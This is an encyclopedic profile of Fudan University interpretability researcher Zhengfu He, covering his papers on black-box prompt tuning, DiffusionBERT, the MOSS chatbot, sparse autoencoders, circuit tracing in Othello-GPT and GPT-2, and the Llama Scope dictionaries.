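# Zhengfu He: interpretability researcher at Fudan University's OpenMOSS team

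## Education, research group and early language-model work

Zhengfu He is a researcher in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. He works in Shanghai, at Fudan University's School of Computer Science and the Shanghai Innovation Institute. The latest paper to document both affiliations is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, April 2026), which lists him eighth of ten authors. He already had ties to both institutions in October 2024, when *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released a large set of interpretability tools for an open language model.

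There is less on record about his education. The author lines on his 2022 papers list Fudan's School of Computer Science but no degrees. His GitHub profile lists projects but no degree, supervisor or year of enrolment.

Most of his work comes from OpenMOSS, a team led by Fudan professor Xipeng Qiu. An older OpenMOSS page lists the team's affiliation as FudanNLP, the university's natural language processing laboratory. The team now describes itself as a research group under the Shanghai Innovation Institute, in close collaboration with Fudan and MOSI Intelligence. Its mechanistic interpretability subgroup maintains *Language-Model-SAEs*, a software package for this research.

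Qiu co-authored all the papers described here. Tianxiang Sun and He were credited equally on two 2022 papers, and Sun led a third. Qinyuan Cheng led a study of whether chatbots can reply that they don't know an answer, then co-authored He's first interpretability paper, on which Xuyang Ge was second author. Ge, Wentao Shu and Junxuan Wang worked with He on *Llama Scope* and the chess paper.

### Tuning prompts instead of models

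Zhengfu He's earliest papers examine how to adapt a language model to a task when changing the model itself is too expensive or impossible. The usual method, fine-tuning, relies on gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change with each of the model's parameters, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. This requires full access to the network, but a company that sells a model as an online service normally gives its customers only the outputs.

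In *BBTv2*, Sun, He and colleagues (2022), with He as second of six authors, tried to do without gradients. They built on Black-Box Tuning, an earlier method of Sun's that places a "continuous prompt" in front of the input. This prompt is a list of vectors that need not correspond to any words. An evolutionary search algorithm generates candidate prompts, runs them through the model, measures the error and shifts the next candidates towards those that did best. A prompt has tens of thousands of dimensions, far too many for such a search, so the algorithm varies only 500 numbers and a fixed random matrix expands them into the full prompt.

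The original method did poorly on entailment tasks (does one sentence follow from another?) and on tasks with many labels. *BBTv2* therefore inserts prompts at every layer of the model. For RoBERTa-large, a model with 24 layers, that means 1.2 million numbers, and the search becomes much harder. The way out lies in the model's residual connections, by which each layer adds its result to what it received. Expanded for three layers, the computation is a sum:

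output = x₁ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃)

Here xᵢ is the input to layer i and fᵢ is what that layer computes. Since the layers' contributions add up, the algorithm can improve one layer's prompt at a time, from the bottom up, with 500 numbers for each. The division is approximate because x₃ already contains what the first two layers added.

With 16 training examples per class, the method averaged 79.01 over seven English tasks, compared with 78.88 for fine-tuning all 355 million parameters and 71.90 for the original Black-Box Tuning. The first two are effectively tied, since scores on single tasks varied by several points with the choice of training examples. On DBpedia, a topic classification task with 14 labels, fine-tuning scored 97.98 and the method 93.64. To support the method, a provider would have to accept vectors at every layer, which an ordinary text interface does not do. Sun and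 colleagues tested only training sets small enough to fit into a single batch, so that the same prompt always received the same score. Larger sets would make the search noisy.

A prompt that starts from random numbers is hard to train on a handful of examples, with or without gradients. Sun, He and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Pre-training of Modular Prompt for Chinese Few-Shot Learning*, addressed this by training the prompts in advance. Sun and He contributed equally. The team trained sets of eight prompts on 38 Chinese language tasks, which they had first rewritten into one common format: a passage, a question and an answer to extract. A "router" of eight on/off switches selects the prompts for each task, and the model receives their combination:

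p = (1/8) Σ wₖpₖ, where each wₖ is 0 or 1

The idea is that each prompt holds a basic skill and that a new task needs a new selection of skills. To adapt to a new task, training first sets the switches that select the prompts, then adjusts the selected prompts.

On seven tasks held out of the preparatory training, the version with prompts at every layer averaged 71.7, against 51.4 for fine-tuning the whole model. Most of these tasks had only 32 training examples. The comparison favors the new method because plain fine-tuning did not use the 15 gigabytes of data from the other 38 tasks. SPoT, which trains a single prompt on the same 38 tasks, is a fairer comparison. It averaged 60.8 and beat the new method on one of the seven tasks, a multiple-choice reading test, by 44.9 to 35.4. On the kinds of tasks covered in the preparatory training, setting only eight switches gave an average of 78.7.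 Sun and colleagues also found eight groups of tasks that shared switch settings, one of which contained all the sentiment tasks. They tested a single base model, so it is unclear how well the result applies to others.

### DiffusionBERT

*DiffusionBERT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which is about generating text, is the first paper to list Zhengfu He as first author. It credits He and Sun equally. The version published in 2023 at the ACL conference on computational linguistics adds Qiong Tang as third author, according to the reference list of *Forward-Free Diffusion Language Models with BPTT-Free Looped Refinement* (2026).

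Most language models, including GPT, write from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. BERT, a widely used model from 2018, is instead trained to restore tokens hidden behind a mask symbol, using the context on both sides. This makes it good at analysing text but poorly suited to writing it. Diffusion models, which had just become the leading method for generating images, also learn to restore missing information. Noise is added to an image step by step until nothing of the image remains, and a network learns to undo each step. *DiffusionBERT* combines the two methods by treating masking as the noise.

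At step t of the forward process, each visible token becomes a mask with probability βₜ, and masked tokens stay masked. A token remains visible through step t with probability (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ). Earlier work had set βₜ = 1/(T − t + 1), where T is the total number of steps. The product then simplifies to 1 − t/T, so half the tokens are masked halfway through and all of them are masked at the end. To write a sentence, the model starts with a row of masks and runs the process backwards. At each step it predicts words for all the positions at once, then masks a share of them again, so better guesses can replace weak ones. In one sample, "that" and the punctuation appeared first, then "today" and "will be", and finally "he", which completed the sentence "today, he will be remembered for that mistake".

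The paper changes this scheme in two places. The first is the noise schedule. The standard one treats all tokens alike, although a name carries far more information than "is" or "the", and models of this kind tend to produce the common, unsurprising words first. The "spindle" schedule gives token i its own chance of survival:

1 − t/T − λ sin(πt/T) · (1 − H̄/Hᵢ)

Hᵢ measures the token's information, H̄ is the average over the sentence, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose λ is 0.3 and a sentence has two tokens with information 1 and 3, which average 2. Halfway through, the sine equals 1, so the common token stays unmasked with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the rare one with probability 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The expected information left is 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2, half of the original 4. The schedule therefore removes information at an even pace while masking the informative words early.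 In reverse, the model fills in the easy words first and the hard ones last. In the paper's example, "Bella is sitting over there", the name is masked first and restored last.

The second change concerns the step number t. Diffusion models normally receive it as an extra input, but BERT's original training had no such input. He and colleagues tried feeding t into every layer, then adding it as an extra token at the front, and then leaving it out, which worked best. The number of masks in the sentence already indicates roughly how far the process has come.

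They trained the 110-million-parameter version of BERT on the One Billion Word dataset, about 30 million English sentences, and compared it with three other models that do not write strictly from left to right. D3PM is a diffusion model that uses masks but starts from random parameters. Diffusion-LM adds continuous noise to word vectors. BERT-Mouth samples words from BERT one position at a time, without diffusion. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, BLEU measures how closely its sentences resemble real ones, and self-BLEU measures how much they resemble one another.

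| Model | Starts from BERT | Perplexity (lower is better) | BLEU (higher is better) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Mouth | yes | 142.89 | 0.2867 | 0.1240 |
| Diffusion-LM | no | 118.62 | 0.3553 | 0.2668 |
| Diffusion-LM | yes | 132.12 | 0.3562 | 0.2798 |
| D3PM, standard schedule | no | 82.34 | 0.3897 | 0.2347 |
| D3PM, spindle schedule | no | 77.50 | 0.4241 | 0.2288 |
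| DiffusionBERT, step number in every layer | yes | 92.53 | 0.3995 | 0.2118 |
| DiffusionBERT, no step number | yes | 78.76 | 0.4213 | 0.2116 |
| DiffusionBERT, no step number, spindle schedule | yes | 63.78 | 0.4358 | 0.2151 |

Starting from BERT helped DiffusionBERT only once the step number was removed, which made the task resemble BERT's pretraining. Starting from BERT made Diffusion-LM worse, and with the step number in every layer, DiffusionBERT had a higher perplexity than D3PM, which had no pretraining. Removing the step number from D3PM instead raised its perplexity to 125.15. These results are fairly good evidence for the paper's main idea, that masking and diffusion work well together because they train the same skill.

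DiffusionBERT did less well against ordinary left-to-right models. A pretrained GPT reached a perplexity of 38.7 in 1.55 seconds of generation, while DiffusionBERT reached 75.66 in 1.80 seconds and 54.63 in more than 27. The DiffusionBERT figures are upper bounds, since nobody can compute the exact value for a diffusion model, but He and colleagues themselves rank it level with a left-to-right model trained from scratch and behind pretrained ones of the same size.

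Text diffusion has since become an active field, and some later models compete with left-to-right baselines. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (October 2026) still uses the older idea. It describes DiffusionBERT as "the most direct precursor to our work" and tests whether a much simpler adaptation of BERT would be enough.

### MOSS and the "I don't know" study

Qiu's group became known outside the field through MOSS, a ChatGPT-like chatbot that it opened to the public on 20 February 2023. According to Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot has potential for enterprise application* (2023), heavy traffic crashed the server, and MOSS was about a tenth of ChatGPT's size. Fudan University's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023), an article in the campus newspaper, names Tianxiang Sun, then a doctoral student, as the main developer. Zhengfu He is the third of 24 authors on the journal paper by Sun,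 Zhang and colleagues, *MOSS*, published in October 2024.

Chinese made up less than 0.1% of the training data of an early version. When Sun tested the model with a question in Chinese, it answered correctly, but in English. Later training added much more Chinese text. According to its model card, OpenMOSS's *moss-moon-003-base* started from CodeGen, an existing model for program code, and was trained further on 100 billion Chinese and 20 billion English tokens. The team then fine-tuned it on about 1.1 million conversations. They wanted to show that a university with limited resources could carry out every step of building a chatbot, and they published the code and the model.

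Chatbots of that generation often invented answers. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun et al., 2024), on which He was eighth of ten authors, describes an attempt to train one to decline instead. The team put each question from a trivia collection to the model Llama-2-7b-chat ten times. If all ten answers were right, the question counted as known, and one of them became the training target. Otherwise, the target was a fixed refusal sentence. The main measure, the "truthful rate", adds up correct answers and refusals of questions that counted as unknown.

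With only an instruction to reply "I don't know" when unsure, the model had a truthful rate of 66.93%. Fine-tuning on the new data raised the rate to 74.75%, but the share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 37.36% to 28.57% because it now declined many that it could have answered. Methods that train on pairs of better and worse replies reversed most of that drop. The highest truthful rate, 78.96%, came from generating ten replies and using a second model to pick one.

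These percentages depend on a strict definition of knowledge, under which a question counts as unknown even if the model answers it correctly nine times out of ten. By that rule, 54.95% of the test questions were unknown, so a model that refused every question would score 54.95%. The gains above that level partly carried over to a different set of questions, where fine-tuning raised the rate from 61.47% to 69.92%. The study examined only the model's answers, not what inside the network distinguishes a question the model can answer from one it cannot.

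In February 2024, a month after that study, He turned to interpretability with *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a small model that plays the board game Othello. Every later entry in the online bibliography *Zhengfu He* is about interpretability, except the journal version of *MOSS* and a correction to it.

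### Transformers, features and sparse autoencoders

The interpretability papers share a few concepts, including the residual stream. All the language models mentioned so far are transformers, which represent each input token as a vector. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *BBTv2* used this same sum of layer contributions to tune one layer at a time, and interpretability researchers can use it to study what each layer contributed.

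Each transformer block contains one attention layer and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, and both write to the residual stream. The attention layer moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads, each of which determines which other tokens to copy from and what to copy. In "Anna lost her keys", a head might carry information about "Anna" to the position of "her". The MLP layer transforms the information already at each position, separately from the other positions.

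These vectors, which researchers call activations, are hard to read because a single number in them, or a single neuron in an MLP layer, usually reflects several unrelated properties of the text. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one recognisable property of the input. The length of the activation along a direction indicates how strongly that property is present.

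The superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, would explain why single neurons are so hard to interpret. In two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with the others. The overlap does little harm if few features are active at once, which is plausible for language because a sentence touches on very few of the subjects a model can handle. In *Llama Scope*, He and colleagues call the hypothesis a valuable framework but note that others have found counterexamples.

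If the hypothesis is roughly right, it should be possible to recover the features by looking for a sparse description of each activation. This is the job of a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small network, trained separately on the activations of a finished model, that rewrites an activation x as

x ≈ Σ wᵢdᵢ, with few non-zero wᵢ

The dᵢ are the directions in a large learned dictionary, one for each feature, and wᵢ is the strength of feature i in this activation. The SAE has an encoder, which computes the strengths from x, and a decoder, which multiplies the directions by their strengths and adds up the results (each also adds a constant, left out here). Training pushes this sum close to x. The number of active features must also stay low. One way to do this is to add a penalty proportional to the total of the strengths. Another, the Top-K method, keeps the K largest strengths and sets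 the rest to zero.

A dictionary with three directions in two dimensions is enough to see how this works:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1)
- d₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

For the activation x = (1.25, 1.55), the encoder scores each feature by multiplying x with the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results, which gives 1.25, 1.55 and 1.99. The first two scores are high only because d₁ and d₂ overlap with d₃. A Top-K autoencoder with K = 1 keeps only the third score and reconstructs x as 1.99 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.59). Using d₁ and d₂ together would reproduce x exactly but require two active features, so an SAE uses the simpler description despite its small error.

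This procedure does not reveal what a feature means. Researchers usually infer the meaning by collecting the inputs that activate the feature most strongly and looking for what they have in common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does the same for a related kind of dictionary. A feature that responds to the names of rivers, for example, gets the label "rivers". The label is a guess, and researchers often check it by strengthening or suppressing the feature inside the model and watching whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

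## First interpretability papers: tracing circuits between features

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, but it doesn't show how the model computed them. Researchers may have plausible labels for thousands of features without knowing which ones activate which others. Zhengfu He and five co-authors took up this problem in their February 2024 Othello paper, on which he is first author. They wanted to trace circuits, which are sets of connected features that together produce a behaviour.

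### Activation patching and its problems

At the time, researchers mostly looked for circuits with activation patching, which replaces an internal activation and measures how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs of the model. The first run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The second uses "The Colosseum is in", where the answer is "Rome". The third repeats the second but overwrites the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the stored value from the first. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably matters for the answer. Researchers then repeat the third run for each of the other components.

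He and colleagues had two main complaints. One was that patching required too many runs. A separate run for each component is manageable for attention heads, but even their small Othello model had about 1,000 active features at each position. To find what activates a single feature, a researcher would have to patch every feature below it, then start again for the next one. The number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

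They also objected that patching puts the model into unnatural states, since the third run mixes activations from two inputs. Zhang and Nanda had found signs of this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on indirect object identification, a task where the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". When they corrupted the prompt with random noise, an attention head that normally helps by signalling a repeated name appeared to harm performance. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, so the noise had probably broken the mechanism they were trying to measure. Swapping in another name did not have this effect, and they recommended doing this instead.

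The complaint about unnatural states has held up fairly well. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside the model's natural range. It is less clear how much harm this does. According to the literature review in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), one team showed that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway, and another disputed how common this is.

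### Calculating contributions without patching

He and colleagues instead calculate how much each feature contributed during an ordinary run. They train one dictionary on the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and one on the output of every attention and MLP layer. The residual stream is the sum of these outputs, so it is also a sum of features, apart from small reconstruction errors and token position information. Dictionaries trained on the residual stream would give a different set of features at each depth, and researchers would first have to match features across depths.

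The easiest step is to trace what an attention head copies. The head first computes attention weights, which determine how much it takes from each token, and then multiplies what it takes by fixed matrices. If one holds the weights at their values from this run, only multiplication and addition remain. The contribution of feature k at one token to a feature at another token is then

contribution = a · wₖ · (e · M dₖ)

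Here a is the attention weight between the two tokens, wₖ and dₖ are the strength and direction of feature k, M is the head's copying matrix, and e is the set of encoder weights that detects the receiving feature. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, a nonlinear operation. The method treats the scaling factor as a constant, as earlier interpretability work had done.

This explains what the head copied but not why it attended to that token. For that, the method looks at the attention scores, the raw numbers that a function called softmax turns into weights. A score depends on two residual streams, one at the token that attends and one at the token it attends to. Since both are sums of features, the score is a sum over feature pairs:

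score = Σₖ Σₗ wₖ vₗ (dₖ · Q dₗ)

Feature k, with strength wₖ, belongs to the attending token, and feature l, with strength vₗ, belongs to the token it attends to. Q is a fixed matrix of the head. The largest terms show which combination of features made the head attend to that token.

MLP layers are harder because each neuron applies a non-linear function to its total input, so the effects of separate features no longer simply add up. The paper's answer is Approximate Direct Contribution, or ADC. It applies to functions of the form z · σ(z), where σ(z) acts as a gate that determines how much of the input z passes through. The method holds each gate at its value from the run and divides the rest among the features:

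ADC(wₖdₖ) = e · B[(A wₖdₖ) · σ(A x)]

The matrix A maps the layer's input x to the neurons, B maps the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream, and the dot inside the brackets denotes elementwise multiplication across the neurons.

For example, suppose a ReLU neuron, which passes on positive totals and otherwise outputs zero, feeds the receiving feature with a weight of 1. If two features supply inputs of 3 and −1, the total is 2, the gate is open, and ADC credits them with 3 and −1. If the inputs are 3 and −4, the total is −1, the gate closes, and both features get 0, even though the second one turned the neuron off. This matters most when the neuron inhibits the receiving feature, because the −4 would then have allowed that feature to activate but would get no credit.

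He and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe a related one. An "or" gate, which should output 1 if feature a or feature b is present, can take the form 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When either feature is present, the ReLU outputs 0 and ADC attributes the gate's output to the constant 1. They suspect this happened with one feature in layer 4, for which ADC identified only constant terms as the main contributors. Patching also has trouble when both features are present, because removing either one does not change the output.

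### Circuits in Othello-GPT

The paper tests the method on Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white pieces, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's pieces between two of their own flips them. The model receives only a list of moves, so it has to work out the board position. Earlier researchers had introduced the model and found that it represents each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent. He and colleagues trained a smaller version, with 1.2 million parameters and 6 layers, on about a billion games. Its accuracy was 99.5%, compared with 99.9% for the original.

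Their dictionaries had 1,024 entries each and contained features for the latest move, the owners of particular tiles, empty tiles and legal moves. These include every type of feature that earlier work had found by looking for specific properties. In the paper's labels, which number layers from 0, L2A474 is feature 474 of the attention layer in block 2, and an M in place of the A marks an MLP layer.

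L2A474 was the most strongly active feature of its layer in a randomly chosen game, just after White had played move 8. It represents the state of six neighbouring tiles. Its three main contributors came from three different moves:

| Contributor | Position in the game | Information for White | Head that carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1M179 | move 6 (White) | d-2 is White's | 5 |
| L1M755 | move 7 (Black) | three tiles from c-2 to e-4 are Black's | 2 |
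| L1M379 | move 8 (White) | d-4 and the newly flipped c-3 are White's | 5 |

Together, the three contributors cover all six tiles. The circuit combines what the model computed at the two earlier moves with the updated state after move 8. Head 5 seems to attend to the player's own moves and head 2 to the opponent's. In each row, a single head accounted for between 105% and 113% of the total contribution, because the other heads' net contribution was slightly negative. The three contributors account for only a small part of L2A474's activation. He and colleagues attribute most of the rest to other features with the same or nearly the same meaning.

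They then asked how the model had detected that the piece on c-3 was flipped. ADC traced L1M379 to three features of the first attention layer, which retrieve the pieces from moves 6, 7 and 8. These pieces form a line of white, black and white. The MLP layer combines the three features like an "and" gate, and the middle piece changes colour.

One of the three, L0A629, receives contributions from two attention heads, 6 and 7, while the other two depend on head 7 alone. The paper presents this as a case of attention superposition, in which a model spreads one attention function over several heads or mixes several functions in one head. If this is common, studying heads one at a time will give incomplete explanations. Zhengfu He's later work on replacing attention layers addresses this problem. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a single feature in a single game, and L2A474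 showed no significant superposition.

In one example, the feature pairs were also easy to interpret. A head in layer 1 attends mostly to the opponent's moves, and its largest terms pair features and position information indicating a black move with those indicating a white one. Position usually indicates colour because the players normally alternate.

To check ADC more broadly, He and colleagues compared it with direct patching, which removes a feature from the input of one layer and recalculates only that layer. They took the three most active features in each of the six MLP layers for ten games, 180 features in total, and listed each feature's five main contributors according to each method. The average overlap, the number of shared contributors divided by the number on either list, was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four contributors have an overlap of 4/6, or about 0.67, so the methods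 typically agreed on about four of the five. This is good agreement, but the comparison covers only the most active features, and the paper did not check the contributors by patching the full model. Direct patching also needs about as many calculations as ADC, so ADC reduces computation only relative to patching that reruns the whole model.

About 75% of the dictionaries' entries were practically never active. In the later MLP layers, the number of features active at once came close to 128, the dimension of the activations, so the descriptions were hardly sparse. He and his colleagues attribute these problems to their training settings and to the game, where a board position has many relevant properties at once. They describe the circuits as selected cases with clean structures and do not claim a universal understanding of the model. They recommend the method as an efficient alternative to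 feature patching but do not claim that it is generally better.

Another gap comes from softmax, which makes tokens compete for a head's attention. A head may attend to one token because all the others have low scores, and the feature pairs behind a single score can't show this. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later split attention scores into feature pairs in Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku (*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, 2025), but they still had to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

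### Skip SAEs and linear computation graphs

In the next paper, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (May 2024), Ge, Zhu and colleagues worked on language instead of Othello and tried to remove the approximation in the MLP layers. Xuyang Ge is the first author and Zhengfu He the fifth of six. A note on the first page lists He as leader of the OpenMOSS interpretability project, which includes this work.

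An ordinary SAE reconstructs its input activation. Ge and colleagues used a variant they called a skip SAE, which predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input and can therefore stand in for the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used the same idea a month later in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, under the more common name "transcoder". They trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

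A transcoder has a ReLU too, but it is much easier to trace through. For any given input, most of its features are inactive and one can leave them out. Each remaining feature simply passes on its total input, so its strength is a weighted sum of the strengths of earlier features:

aᵤ = Σ kᵥᵤ aᵥ

The weight kᵥᵤ measures how strongly feature v acts on feature u. With the attention weights held constant as before, the whole run becomes a linear computation graph, a network of active features connected only by multiplication and addition. ADC instead freezes the neurons of the original MLP layer, but most neurons have no clear meaning, whereas many transcoder features do.

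Ge and colleagues write that their graph involves no linear approximation. That is true of the model with transcoders in it, but the transcoders only approximate the original layers. In GPT-2 small, they captured 94% of the variance in the first MLP layer's output and between 73% and 86% in the others. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, other researchers have found that SAE reconstructions often diverge from natural activations too, so avoiding patching doesn't entirely remove that problem. The blind spot in the ReLU example also remains. A feature with inputs of 3 and −4 is inactive, so the graph omits both the feature and the evidence of what suppressed it.

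Skip SAEs did not do noticeably worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. They improved both reconstruction and sparsity in 8 of the 12 layers. Each had 24,576 features, with 20 to 95 active on an average token.

### Hierarchical tracing

Even one sentence produces a graph too large to read. To shrink it, Ge and colleagues give each feature v a score for its effect on an output t:

score = aᵥ · ∂aₜ/∂aᵥ

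A feature's score is its strength times the change in the output per unit of that strength. The usual procedure works backwards through the whole graph to calculate every score, then deletes the features below a threshold. The paper's method, Hierarchical Attribution, deletes them as it works backwards, so a deleted feature contributes nothing to the scores of the features before it.

Suppose the threshold is 1, and an early feature acts on the output only through six later ones, each of which adds 0.5. The early feature scores 3, so the usual procedure keeps it but deletes the six, leaving it with no connection to the output. Hierarchical Attribution deletes the six first, so the early feature's score falls to 0.

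In the reduced graph, the output equals the sum of the scores at its starting points, such as the token embeddings. Researchers can therefore calculate directly how much of the output a circuit explains, without removing components from the running model. Removing components can mislead them because other components sometimes compensate. In a small test on 20 examples of the "John and Mary" task, with 30 different thresholds, Hierarchical Attribution consistently found circuits that explained more of the output than circuits of the same size found by the usual procedure. According to the published pseudocode, a positive threshold also deletes every feature with a negative score, so the resulting circuits leave out anything that lowers the output.

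### What the circuits in GPT-2 looked like

For one of the simpler circuits, Ge and colleagues compared contributions directly, which also let them see inhibition. GPT-2 small has features that activate on text inside brackets, and more strongly when the brackets are nested. In the template "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", a feature for opening brackets contributed 104.1% of this activation at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3". The figure at "3" is so high because a closing bracket has just appeared, and the feature for closing brackets reduces the activation. On average, 83.8% of the opening bracket's contribution passed through a single attention head.

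They also looked at induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated sequence as it continued before. In a sentence about "WebM" video, the model has to predict "M" after the second "Web". A feature for the letter M at its first occurrence supplied 35.0% of the activation of the feature that predicts "M", and seven related features supplied 33.0%. Earlier research had described the attention heads that do this copying. The feature pairs add an explanation of why the head attends to the first "M". A "Web" feature at the current token matches a feature at the first "M" that indicates that the previous token was "Web". A head in an earlier layer creates this second feature. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which replaces the attention layers as well, reuses this analysis of feature pairs.

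The most interesting result concerns indirect object identification. GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Mary" after both of these prompts:

- "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to"
- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to"

Earlier studies treated them as the same task, and both involve the same attention heads, but Ge and colleagues found that the features are different. In the second prompt, "Mary" follows "and", which activates a feature for the second of two linked names. The repeated "John" leads the model to look for the name after "and", and a later head copies it. This can't work in the first prompt because "Mary" comes before "and". There, the name activates a feature for people or objects likely to be the main topic, and the model retrieves that instead.

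Studying attention heads alone would not have revealed this difference. However, Ge and colleagues call their interpretation of the features "non-rigorous", and they based it on one example of each sentence type. They also warn that their circuits are specific to certain inputs and may not generalise. Dunefsky and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting each connection between transcoder features into a part that depends on the input and a part that is the same for all inputs.

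## Llama Scope and the comparison of features across models

The work on circuits in GPT-2 small relied on dictionaries that the team had trained for that model. Studying a larger model in the same way meant training new ones, which takes a lot of computing power. In October 2024, Zhengfu He (the first author), Shu and colleagues released *Llama Scope*, a ready-made set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

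The set contains 256 dictionaries. The model has 32 layers, and the team covered four positions in each: the residual stream, the output of the attention layer, the output of the MLP layer, and a transcoder that stands in for the MLP layer. Each position has one dictionary with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000. That makes roughly 21 million features, though many probably represent the same property at different depths.

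The two sizes let researchers study feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. He and colleagues concluded from the geometry of the learned directions that splitting also uncovers new features. This matters because a larger dictionary would add little if it only divided the same features more finely. They also evaluated the dictionaries on fine-tuned versions of Llama, since people often use such dictionaries on chat models, and on texts longer than those used in training.

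Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features, hosts the dictionaries that He and colleagues released. They hoped that a shared set of features would give researchers a "common language" and that such tools might eventually help against hallucination and unsafe behaviour. Zhengfu He does not appear to have made any other public statement on AI safety.

### Training the dictionaries

*Llama Scope* uses the Top-K method, with K = 50, but changes how it picks the features. The learned directions can differ in length, and at equal strength a feature with a long direction changes the reconstruction more than one with a short direction. The team therefore ranked features by strength times length:

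score = wᵢ · ‖dᵢ‖

Suppose K is 2 and three features compete:

| Feature | Strength | Length of direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary Top-K would keep A and B, which have the highest strengths. The weighted version keeps B and C, which contribute most to the reconstruction.

K also started high and fell gradually to 50 over the first 10% of training steps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, later found evidence that starting high works better than starting low. They built artificial data in which 11 features were active on average. An autoencoder that started with 20 active features and came down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started with 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong features at the end.

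After training, He and colleagues replaced the Top-K rule with a fixed threshold, a method called JumpReLU. Top-K keeps 50 features for every token, while a threshold lets the number vary with the token. In the table's example, a threshold of 1.2 would keep the same features as Top-K. If the next token produced scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, Top-K would keep the last two and the threshold only the last. A threshold also lets researchers check one feature without computing all the others.

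It isn't clear that 50 active features was the right number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most commonly used SAEs keep too few features active, and that this damages the features. An autoencoder with too low a limit can reduce its error by mixing features that tend to occur together, or by subtracting features that rarely do. A feature for French poetry might then include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature. On their artificial data, an autoencoder limited to 5 active features had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features with the same limit.

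This is a problem for the whole field, because researchers usually judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity, and the wrong dictionary would have scored higher on that test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found similar patterns in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Nobody knows how many features are really active in Llama-3.1-8B, so 50 may or may not be too low, and good reconstruction alone can't show which.

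### Are sparse autoencoders useful?

SAEs take a lot of compute to train, so they should do something that methods needing less compute can't. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with several alternatives on two tasks. It used Gemma Scope, a similar set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and sampled 500 concepts per layer for two layers in each of two models.

In the detection task, a method must recognise texts that contain a concept. The score is the probability that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the steering task, the model must answer an ordinary instruction while bringing in the concept. With SAEs, steering means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction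 and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
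| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Difference in means, one of the simplest such methods, averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. It beat SAEs on both tasks, but it requires someone to name the concept and collect examples first, which an SAE does not.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the feature labels, which were written by a language model and tend to describe single words rather than broader ideas. The detection results support this, since choosing features with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But SAEs then only matched word counting, and the change did not improve steering.

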